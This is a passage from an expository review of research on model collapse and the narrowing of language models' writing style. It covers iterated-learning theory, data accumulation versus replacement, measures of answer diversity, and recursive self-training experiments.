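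Riis proves that descriptive publication has stable states only where this gap is zero. In those states a short context captures every pattern in the text, so planning further ahead brings no benefit. Normative publication can settle into a stable state with a gap above zero if its standard requires patterns the short-context model can't produce. If the writers look *L* symbols further ahead than the model and the alphabet has *s* symbols, the gap can be as large as *L* log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits.

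Each of these two kinds of stable state can include many different texts, and the descriptive kind includes infinitely many. Without random sampling, where a body of text ends up depends partly on where it started. The theorem therefore predicts shallower text, but not that every model will arrive at the same style.

Riis compared the two kinds of publication in a simulation with a five-symbol alphabet, trigram models and blocks of five symbols. In each of 40 generations, writers with the longer view produced 80% of the new text and ordinary trigram models produced the rest. The gap fell below 0.00001 bits under descriptive publication and settled at 2.57 bits under normative publication, out of a maximum of about 4.64. However, the normative writers drew their text from a fixed source that already contained the longer patterns, and didn't judge anything. The simulation therefore shows that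 a steady supply of longer patterns can preserve them, but it didn't test whether editors or automatic graders provide such a supply.

A filter can also preserve one kind of structure while reducing variety. In a test on Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis favored words that let the trigram model continue for several more steps without falling back on a shorter context. The model used its full context for longer, but its text became more repetitive. A filter for correct proofs might similarly preserve long chains of reasoning while favoring a single way of writing them.

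Riis uses another theorem to connect n-gram models to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Under this theorem, a model trained to predict published text approaches the word frequencies in that text as closely as its design allows. A new model can therefore inherit the effects of a filter without having a filter itself. The theorem covers training on text but not the rewards used in post-training. Riis doesn't claim that transformers behave like n-gram models. Neural models give every possible token at least some probability, so they can in principle output a word they have never seen.

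### Learners with the same biases

Researchers who study the evolution of human language use a model called iterated learning. One learner hears some sentences, infers a language from them and produces new sentences, from which the next learner does the same. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if the learners follow the rules of probability. Each learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities that describes how readily it adopts each possible language *h*. After hearing data *d*, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

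$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Suppose each learner then picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities. In the long run, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. To see why, suppose that the chance of each language in one generation already matches the prior. The data then have their average probabilities *P*(*d*), and the chance that the next learner picks language *h* is

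$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=P(h)$$

A chain that starts at the prior therefore stays there, and one that starts elsewhere moves toward it, because the prior affects every generation while the original data are used only once.

*Words as alleles* (Reali and Griffiths, 2010) connected this theory to drift by showing that when Bayesian learners pass on the relative frequencies of competing words, the process is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model. So drift can arise from learning as well as from simple copying, and a bias adds a steady pull in one direction.

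The strength of that pull depends on how much data each learner receives. Suppose a learner's bias toward an even split between two words has the same weight as 100 observations, and the learner receives 900 words from its predecessor. On average, each generation moves a tenth of the way toward an even split. If one lineage starts with 80% of the first word and another with 20%, the expected gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 21 after ten generations. With 99,900 words per generation, the gap would still be more than 59 points. A shared bias can make lineages with different data converge, but a weak bias may need many generations to do so.

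The outcome also depends on how learners choose a language. Griffiths and Kalish describe two languages that use a word for different but overlapping sets of objects. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the previous speaker uses the word for it. Suppose the languages agree on half the objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and learners begin with a 60% preference for the first language. If learners choose at random according to their updated probabilities, 60% of generations speak the first language in the long run. If each learner instead picks the more probable language, about 95% do, because an object on which the languages agree provides no evidence and the learner then picks the language it initially preferred. Any initial preference for the first language between 50% and 95% would give the same result.

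This difference affects how alike separate lineages become. Two independent chains of random choosers would have the same language about 52% of the time, compared with about 91% for chains that always pick the more probable language. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, can count as picking the most probable hypothesis. A weak bias shared by many developers' models could therefore have a large effect. But a language model's hypothesis is a whole set of probabilities for text, and the most probable hypothesis may still produce varied writing.

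A language model's equivalent of a prior is anything that makes some kinds of text easier to learn than others. It could include the network's design, the way software divides text into tokens, and the training method. If a developer fine-tunes the same base model in every generation, it could also include that model's existing stylistic tendencies. Developers make many of the same choices, so their models might converge even if their data differ. Nobody can yet inspect a model's prior directly to see which sentence rhythms or openings it favors. However, according to *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, iterated learning on its own generally leads to simpler and more regular languages, which supports the prediction from dialect research that simple forms will spread.

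The theorem also holds only if every learner has the same prior and learns only from its predecessor, and if the chain can move between languages. If two languages never produce the same data, neither can turn into the other, and the first learner's language lasts forever. Convergence to a prior also does not always reduce variety. If the original text was less varied than the learners' prior, later generations would become more varied.

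### Discarding earlier data or keeping it

Many theorems about model collapse concern a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. It can represent a single measurable feature of style, though not the text itself. Suppose sentence lengths follow a bell curve. Each model estimates the average length and the spread from a sample of sentences, then writes new sentences to match.

In the replace regime, where each model learns only from the last one's output, the spread of sentence lengths tends to shrink. The usual estimate of variance from *n* sentences is, on average, 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance. With 100 sentences per generation, the expected variance falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations, and to about 5% after 300. The average length also drifts at random, so sentence lengths cluster more tightly around a value that has less and less to do with the original average.

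Correcting the estimate keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't solve the problem, because each generation still multiplies the actual variance by a random factor. If that factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, its average would be 1, but one increase and one decrease would leave 75% of the starting value. Over many generations, the typical variance approaches zero, while a few very large values keep the average from falling. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proved that collapse happens with probability 1 in simplified Gaussian and regression problems unless the dataset grows fast enough or developers retain the data.

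The accumulate regime, which keeps all earlier data, limits the error because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total. Suppose every batch contains *n* sentences and the spread stays fixed at *σ*. The first model's estimate of the average length has an expected squared error of *σ*²/*n*. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount again. Under accumulation, the second batch is only half the data, so it adds a quarter as much, the third adds a ninth, and so on:

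$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\cdots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

| Generation | Squared error under replacement (first model = 1) | Squared error under accumulation (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | 1.64 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* proved a similar contrast for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. Even when the error stays within a bound, it does not disappear, because in this calculation more synthetic text never corrects the first model's mistakes and adds new ones.

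*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies another way regression can lose information, which occurs when models have fewer examples than unknown weights. Each model labels data for the next and can pass on only the part of the original signal that its own examples reveal. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each generation has 500 examples for 1,000 weights, about half the signal's squared size survives each step, and less than a thousandth remains after ten generations.

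Zhang and Chen also identify a case in which accumulation fails. Analysts with thousands of variables often keep only those most strongly correlated with the outcome and then fit a model to them. If labels from earlier models have made an irrelevant variable look more important than a relevant one in the combined data, adding more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake. Accumulation works if the relevant variables still have stronger correlations with the outcome in the combined data and the sample is large enough to show it. A developer who selects training text by an automatic score could face a similar problem, because more text would not bring back a style that consistently scores too low to be selected.

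Zhang and Chen, citing a 2025 paper by Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir, say that accumulation avoids collapse only when the models and data meet certain technical requirements, called regularity conditions. Large neural networks may not meet them, so the bound for simple averages does not automatically apply to those networks.

### When human text becomes a shrinking share

Developers keep collecting new human text, but often can't tell it apart from model output. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes this situation. In its setup, each generation keeps all earlier data and adds a batch that mixes real data with the current model's output. It then estimates the average and spread of a Gaussian from the whole collection without knowing which items are real. Earlier guarantees were narrower. For example, Barzilai and Shamir's covered only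 a limited number of generations for a given sample size and assumed no new real data after the start.

Let *q<sub>t</sub>* be the real share of batch *t*, and let *w<sub>t</sub>* be that batch's share of all the data once it has joined the collection. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} q_t\,w_t=\infty$$

Each term is the amount of fresh real data divided by the size of the whole collection. If all batches are the same size, *w<sub>t</sub>* shrinks roughly like 1/*t*. Any fixed share of real data in each batch, even 1%, then meets the condition, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

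The real share can fall toward zero and still meet the condition if it falls slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/ln *t* does, but one that falls like 1/√*t* does not, even though it stays above 1% for nearly 10,000 generations. When the condition fails, the error settles above zero. With no new real data, the expected squared error of the average stays between one and two times its starting value.

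This result is less reassuring over the number of generations that developers are likely to train. If model output makes up less than half of each new batch, the error in the average falls at the same rate as with real data alone. Above half, the error falls much more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much when 99% is. In a simulation that began with 20 real items and added ten per generation, the error at 90% synthetic rose by 25% before it started to fall.

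Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on a collection of small photographs. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever new batches included real images. Without real images, it never improved, though the damage stayed limited. When most new images were synthetic, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that the simple model and training method may be responsible.

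Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to style. The model is a Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data, so it can represent the true distribution exactly, and the data contain nothing comparable to a rare idiom that could be lost. The synthetic data are unfiltered samples from earlier generations of the same model, which leaves out the effects of temperature, rewards and exchanges between different developers' models. The theorem also assumes that the source of real data doesn't change. If people adopt phrases from the models they use, new human text will carry those phrases into the training data, and the original variety could disappear even while the theorem's condition holds.

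## How to measure diversity and detect its loss

The theories described so far predict that later models will lose rare words and use common ones more. To check this in real models, researchers have to measure how varied a set of answers is. Many measures exist, and two reasonable ones can rank the same sets of answers in opposite orders.

### Counting one-word answers

One-word answers are the easiest to compare because two of them either match or don't. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers that name tree *i*, the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ is

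$$D = 1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model says *oak* 90% of the time and *pine* 10% of the time, *D* is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18.

Entropy gives more weight to rare answers:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The result is in bits. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the effective number of answers, the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. A model that chooses evenly among four trees has an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. The model that usually says *oak* has an entropy of about 0.47 bits and an effective number of about 1.4.

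The choice between these measures matters because model collapse begins in the tail. Suppose a model outputs *oak* 90% of the time and divides the other 10% evenly among 100 rarer trees, including pine. Its successor outputs *oak* 90% of the time and *pine* the other 10%. The successor has lost 99 trees, but *D* falls only from 0.190 to 0.180, while the effective number falls from about 2.2 to 1.4. A count of distinct answers would fall from 101 to 2, but finding all 101 would take thousands of samples from the older model. With only eight samples from either model, there is a 43% chance that every answer is *oak*.

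Such disagreements also occur in real data. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people's sentence completions had higher entropy than any model's but only average concentration, a measure that, like *D*, sums squared shares. An effective number near 2 can mean either two equally common answers or one dominant answer and a long tail. Only the share of the most common answer distinguishes these cases.

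Parikh's census of one-word answers uses answer-choice surprisal, which scores how unusual a model's answers are among those of all the other models. The surprisal of answer *a* is

$$s(a)=-\log_2\frac{n_a+1}{N+V}$$

*n<sub>a</sub>* is how often the other models gave that answer, *N* is the total number of answers they gave, and *V* is the number of different answers to the prompt. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose the other models named ten different trees in 800 answers, and 760 of those answers were *oak*. An answer of *oak* then scores about 0.09 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores about 9.7. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. The scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Each additional bit means the answers are half as likely among the other models.

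Surprisal measures unusualness, not variety. A model that always outputs *gouda* can score high without varying its answer, so Parikh also reports how many different answers each model gives. A model's score can also change because the other models changed. This matters little within one census, since removing each model's relatives from the comparison barely changed the ranking (correlation 0.993).

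The one-word limit has a larger effect. When Parikh dropped it, *oak* still led by the same margin, but the models' new ranking correlated only moderately with the old one (0.58). The limit also changed the most common answer to some prompts. When models were asked for a painter, *Picasso* made up 59% of one-word answers, while Vincent van Gogh was the most common answer in free replies.

### Separating variety within models from variety between them

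Suppose researchers pool equal numbers of answers from *M* models. The chance that two answers from the pool differ splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\text{pool}}=D_{\text{within}}+D_{\text{between}}$$

*D*<sub>within</sub> is the average of the models' own values of *D*. *D*<sub>between</sub> measures how far each model's share for an answer, *p<sub>mi</sub>*, lies from the pool's share, *p̄<sub>i</sub>*:

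$$D_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_i\left(p_{mi}-\bar p_i\right)^2$$

| Behavior of two models | Pool | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say *oak* 90% and *pine* 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| One always says *oak*, the other always says *pine* | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One says *oak* 90% and *pine* 10%, the other the reverse | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The pool is half *oak* and half *pine* in both of the last two rows, so nobody could distinguish those cases using the pooled answers alone. Two models that never agree score only 0.50 because half of all random pairs come from the same model, and those pairs always match.

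When total diversity falls, the split shows whether each model has become more repetitive or the models have become more alike.

### Measuring longer texts

Two long answers almost never match exactly, so researchers compare their features instead. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) uses separate measures for words, sentence structure and meaning.

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, for a ratio of 0.8. Distinct-*n* does the same for sequences of *n* words. Both ratios fall as a text gets longer because more of its words repeat earlier ones. Guo and colleagues therefore cut all texts to the same length before calculating the ratios.

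The number of texts causes a similar problem. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) had 50 answers per prompt from each model but only about three from people. A larger pool contains more repeated sequences, so distinct-*n* would have made the models look less varied even if they weren't. The researchers therefore compared answers two at a time. For each pair, they divided the number of four-character sequences found in both answers by the number found in either.

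Word-based measures miss paraphrase, such as two answers that recommend the same tram line in different words. They can also rate two answers as similar when the answers use the same words to recommend different things. The type-token ratio of a single text doesn't measure repetition across texts, since a model could produce the same paragraph every time and still score high if that paragraph's vocabulary is varied.

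Guo and colleagues measured the diversity of sentence structure with software that turns each sentence into a tree showing which words depend on which. They converted the trees into vectors, with similar trees close together, and took the average distance between the vectors. This can reveal that a model keeps reusing one sentence pattern with new vocabulary. It doesn't cover headings, lists or the order of ideas, and any parsing errors affect the score.

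For meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts about similar things point in similar directions. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, with 1 for identical directions. The diversity of *n* answers with vectors *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>n</sub>* is their average distance:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(z_i,z_j)\right)$$

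Embedding similarity is a poor guide to style. Qiu and colleagues compared it with human ratings of 90 pairs of answers. It correlated moderately with how similar people found the meanings (0.42), though less than a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence (0.61). Its correlation with how similar people found the form was only 0.14, which was not statistically significant. People's ratings of form depended heavily on whether both answers used lists, which embedding similarity barely reflected. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its similarity of form 1 out of 5.

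Embeddings of style can show differences that embeddings of meaning miss. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the average distances between essays were almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an embedding of style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Each collection mixed essays on different topics, so the scores for meaning may mostly reflect the assigned topics, but the gap in style is harder to explain that way.

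An average distance also can't show how many different ways the answers vary. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, propose a measure that can. They put the vectors side by side in a matrix *M*, multiply it by its own transpose to get a matrix *G*, and compute

$$\log\det G=\sum_j \log\lambda_j$$

Each *λ<sub>j</sub>* reflects how far the vectors extend in one direction. If the answers stop using a direction, its *λ* approaches zero and the total falls sharply, even if the average distance hardly changes. The total also grows with the number of answers, so the researchers subtract a correction for sample size. The method requires only a model's outputs, but there must be more outputs than the vectors have dimensions, which can mean several hundred or more. It also weights trivial and important directions equally.

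Average distance and the number of directions in which answers vary can give opposite results. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models. Metaphors about time were the least diverse of the 12 by average distance within each model, but among the most diverse by two measures of how many directions the answers used. The answers stayed close to one image, a river, while their small differences went in many directions.

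### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The paper by Jiang and colleagues is the best-known evidence that models give similar answers, and the argument over it is about measurement. They gave 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description, to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

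The average similarity between different models' answers, measured with an OpenAI embedding, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Answers from the same model were more similar, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family also produced the same motto, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began phrases about a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our."

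The researchers also plotted the metaphors about time in two dimensions and described two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver." Schaeffer and colleagues quote and dispute a stronger wording, that the answers "form just two primary clusters."

#### One dominant image and a long tail

Reducing long vectors to a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with newer models, the plots captured 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding. Three clustering methods that used more of the variation found between 4 and 52 groups per topic.

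They then had Claude Fable 5 read the answers about time and record what each compared time to, which required no embeddings. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, the next most common image, and 13.6% a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Among 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from their own study, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used anything related to weaving.

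The effective number of images in the newer answers was 6.2, but much of the tail came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors per answer. Among the 617 answers that used only one image, 85.1% used a river and the effective number was 1.9. The correction to the original claim is therefore about the shape of the distribution, which had one dominant metaphor and no second main one. Time was also a favorable example for that claim, since most of the other topics produced more varied metaphors.

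#### What to compare a similarity score with

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a null distribution, the values one would expect if the models were not converging. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of about 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts, but noted that this was only a reference for the scale. Almost any two relevant answers to the same question would score higher.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter comparison from pairs of answers that give different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found these pairs both by clustering the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas. The pairs found by clustering had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that the original study treated as high. The pairs found by labeling had a median of 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8.

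The lowest similarity between models in the original study, 0.71, is about the same as the similarity between answers with different ideas. Similarity was also a weak test of whether two answers shared an idea. When one pair of answers shared an idea and another pair didn't, the pair that shared an idea scored higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of the effect remained under the stricter comparison. In one of the original study's runs, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. However, the pairs in that run were answers from the same model, while the different-idea pairs came from a pool of 43 models. The excess is therefore better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other.

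The stricter comparison may also be too strict for questions about style. Language models wrote all the different-idea pairs, so any style the models share raises the baseline. Subtracting that baseline could remove some of the convergence that a study of style is meant to measure.

The same problem affects another of the original results. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model wrote in its own way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers chosen at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is between these extremes, and nobody knows what number 25 independent writers would produce.

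Splitting the variety into within-model and between-model parts shows how much the models differ from one another. The formula for *D* also works with embedding distances in place of matches and mismatches. In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors, the average distance across the whole pool was 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models and 0.150, or 44%, was between them. Most models preferred the same image for time, but across the twelve topics their answers were far from interchangeable.

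#### Comparing models with people

The original study had no human answers. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might have given it just as often. Two other studies provide human comparisons.

Davey and colleagues used 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered, and collected 50 answers to each from 23 models. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.857 between answers from the same model. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. Comparing one model with several people mixes a writer's habits with differences between writers. Comparing different models with different people avoids this problem, and the models' answers were still more similar by 0.093.

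Parikh compared the one-word answers with a 2004 survey in which American students listed members of categories such as trees and fruits. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. With one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The tasks differed, since the students listed as many examples as they could. The students were more uniform than the models on one question, which asked for a country. Among the students, 66% named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

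Together these studies make it likely that models are less varied than people on open-ended prompts. They don't establish that models are becoming more alike, or that training on each other's text is the cause.

### Other things that look like convergence

Answer length can distort a comparison of diversity. In Davey and colleagues' data, models wrote about four times as much as people. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in diversity between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers barely changed. But the cut shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the people's, so the researchers were often comparing the opening of a model's answer with a person's complete answer. They also didn't test whether length affected the comparison between different models.

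Formatting can make models look more alike or more different than they are. In Parikh's pilot, ERNIE 4.5 seemed unusual in content because of its wordiness and layout. A prompt that asks for bullet points can instead make models look alike, because every model that follows the instruction will produce them. Qiu and colleagues removed such instructions before comparing models.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the embedding model. Davey and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model were more similar to each other than different people's answers were, by 0.200 with one embedding and by 0.143 with another. A measure based on four-character sequences, which uses no embedding, showed a gap in the same direction. The ranking of languages, however, was similar across embeddings but had no clear relationship to the ranking from character sequences, so a finding that one language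 has lost more variety than another could depend on the measure.

Incoherent text can look diverse. In the same study, the smallest models appeared highly varied in Japanese and Basque because their incoherent output differed from one sample to the next. A later model that wrote coherently would then seem to have lost diversity.

Sampling settings are another problem, because companies don't always apply the temperature that a researcher requests. Parikh reran the whole census at a temperature of 0, which should make a model give nearly the same answer every time. For 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the answers varied as much as before. Some models that did respond to the setting changed completely. WizardLM-2 went from the fifth most unusual model to the least unusual, so its unusual answers had come from random sampling rather than from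 unusual first choices.

Reasoning settings had a similar effect. Across the 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning first, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with their normal settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning switched off. If a company turned reasoning on by default between two releases, its model could look more conformist without any change in training.

One sample per model is not enough to separate the two kinds of variety. Two models that choose evenly among the same four trees, as in the earlier example, would usually look distinct if each gave only one answer. More samples also make rare answers easier to detect. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 66% chance of not appearing in eight samples, but only an 8% chance in 50.

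### A protocol for detecting lost diversity

A study that avoids these problems would run a fixed set of prompts on every release. Researchers can't always fill gaps later, because companies withdraw old models. Two of the 15 models Schaeffer and colleagues used were no longer available by the time of a follow-up check. The prompts should include one-word questions and requests for long answers in several genres, since a style may survive in only some of them.

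Each model would answer each prompt many times. Fifty samples, the number used in several of these studies, would reveal most answers that a model gives at least 5% of the time. Researchers would record the reasoning setting and test whether the temperature setting takes effect. They would then report variety within each model separately from variety between models, along with the share of the most common answer and the number of rare answers.

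The human baseline needs as many people per prompt as possible, and some assurance that they wrote the answers themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that model-written survey answers had an average similarity of 0.535 to one another, compared with 0.347 for people's answers. A baseline containing many model-written answers would make people look almost as uniform as models. Text written before ChatGPT's release avoids this problem, and it won't change if people later adopt phrases from the models they use.

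The right null distribution depends on the question. In a test for shared ideas, it is the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. In a test for change over time, it is the difference between two random halves of one model's answers. Parikh gave 41 models the same prompts again after about three months. The distribution of their pooled answers had changed by 0.031 bits per category, but random halves of the same data differed by 0.028, so there was almost no change beyond sampling noise.

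Form and content need separate scores because they can give opposite results. Qiu and colleagues compared three average distances for each measure: between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any prompt. They combined them as

$$N=\frac{d_{\text{random}}-d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{random}}-d_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means different models' answers are as close to each other as answers from a single model, and 0 means they are no closer than random answers.

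| Feature | Distance within a model | Distance between models | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, by embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.905 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.700 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.101 |

These 18 models look nearly interchangeable when compared by meaning, but they are easy to tell apart by their openings and closings. The high score for meaning needs care because random answers come from different prompts and are therefore very far apart, which pushes *N* toward 1. Measured directly, answers from different models were 74% farther apart than answers from the same model.

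Finally, the study would compare each release with earlier ones from the same lineage and tier, meaning models of similar size and price. Otherwise, a difference between a company's large model one year and its small model the next could reflect size rather than time. In Parikh's census, models from six major providers seemed to grow more conformist with each release, but the trend shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant once small models and flagships were compared separately.

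## Experiments with one line of models

Researchers can test these theories by having a small model write text, training a model on that text, and repeating the process. They can keep the prompts, training method and measurements the same in every generation. Most such experiments follow a single line of models, so they can show how self-training changes one model's writing, but not whether different developers' models become alike.

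### The first experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known of these experiments. The researchers first fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They repeated this up to a ninth generation and ran the whole series five times.

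They judged each generation by its perplexity on the original articles, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Fine-tuning on the human text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on model-written text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly. However, those models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human text.

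Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes another ten-generation experiment, in which the original model assigned lower probability to later text overall. Retraining doesn't always make text more typical, because errors also accumulate.

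Shumailov and colleagues generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end. Like a low temperature, this selects for common wording, so chance alone can't explain the narrowing they found.

Perplexity doesn't measure variety directly. Guo and colleagues did so in 2023, using the measures of words, sentence structure and meaning described earlier. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family, on human-written news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories. Each later generation started again from the base model and trained only on the previous generation's output. In this table, higher scores mean more variety:

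| Task | Measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Distinct three-word sequences | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Distinct three-word sequences | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Distinct three-word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
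| | Sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Variety of wording fell in all three tasks, while variety of meaning hardly changed. But much of the loss came before any model had trained on synthetic text. Generation 1 was trained only on human stories, and its score for three-word sequences was 26 points below people's. The score fell by less than 6 more points over the next five generations.

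Guo and colleagues concluded that creative tasks lose variety fastest, but their figures support this only for sentence structure, and only narrowly. From generation 1 to generation 6, variety in sentence structure fell by 54% in stories and 50% in news summaries. Distinct three-word sequences declined least in stories, by 13%, compared with 28% in summaries and 39% in abstracts. The tasks also used different temperatures, from 0.3 for summaries to 0.7 for stories, so the kind of writing wasn't the only difference between them.

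Links to code or data, which published abstracts in the field often include, are a clear example of a common habit taking over. One fifth-generation abstract had five links, although the human original had none.

### How self-training reshaped GPT-2's style

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) examined which parts of a model's style grow and which shrink. The experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and four other models with up to 2.8 billion. In each generation, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens from the same 32 prompts and then trained on those texts. Each generation started from the previous generation's weights. Liu followed every model for eleven generations, counting the original.

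Liu chose 17 features in advance and assigned each a structural depth, the minimum number of nested grammatical relations that a sentence needs in order to contain it. Discourse markers such as *however* and *moreover* have a depth of 0, since they can go almost anywhere. These are the changes in GPT-2's text:

| Depth | Features that grew | Features that shrank | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
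| 0 | Discourse markers +126%, hedges such as *perhaps* +44%, em dashes +29% | Exclamation marks −99% | +25% |
| 1 | Regular past tense +80%, conjunctions at the start of a sentence +19% | Other coordination −14%, quotation marks −15%, semicolons −64%, colons −65% | −10% |
| 2 | Adverbial clauses +2% | Relative clauses −28%, irregular past tense −52%, passives −56%, parentheses −57%, question marks −92% | −47% |
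| 3 | None | Subjunctives −53% | −53% |

Most of the losses had occurred by the fourth generation. Passives fell to 33% of their original rate, then recovered to 45% by the end. Subjunctives followed a similar course. The text seems to have settled into a new style instead of losing these structures completely.

Liu suggests that self-training explains why people associate features such as em dashes and words like *moreover* with AI writing, but self-training alone doesn't seem to be enough to make these features spread. Their growth depended on how the models sampled text. The main runs excluded unlikely tokens and penalized repetition. When Liu sampled from GPT-2's unaltered probabilities for five generations, features at depth 0 declined by about 11%.

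Common measures of complexity rose over the same generations. The average depth of GPT-2's sentence trees increased by 45% and the average word length by 25%. The type-token ratio, measured in 100-word windows, rose from 89% to 98%. Liu concludes that the text looked richer while its clause structure was deteriorating.

This contrast is probably overstated. Liu counted the 17 features per token but measured tree depth per sentence, so longer sentences alone could have made the trees deeper. Subordinate clauses per sentence rose by 33%. Liu's example of shallow structure, a sentence about climate change from the last generation, contains clauses beginning with *that*, *while* and *how quickly*. The penalty for repetition may also explain the type-token ratio, since people rarely write 100 words with only two repeats.

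Guo and colleagues found that the type-token ratio fell, but they calculated it over large collections of text, where repetition between passages also lowers it. The two results are therefore compatible.

### Whether structural depth predicts the losses

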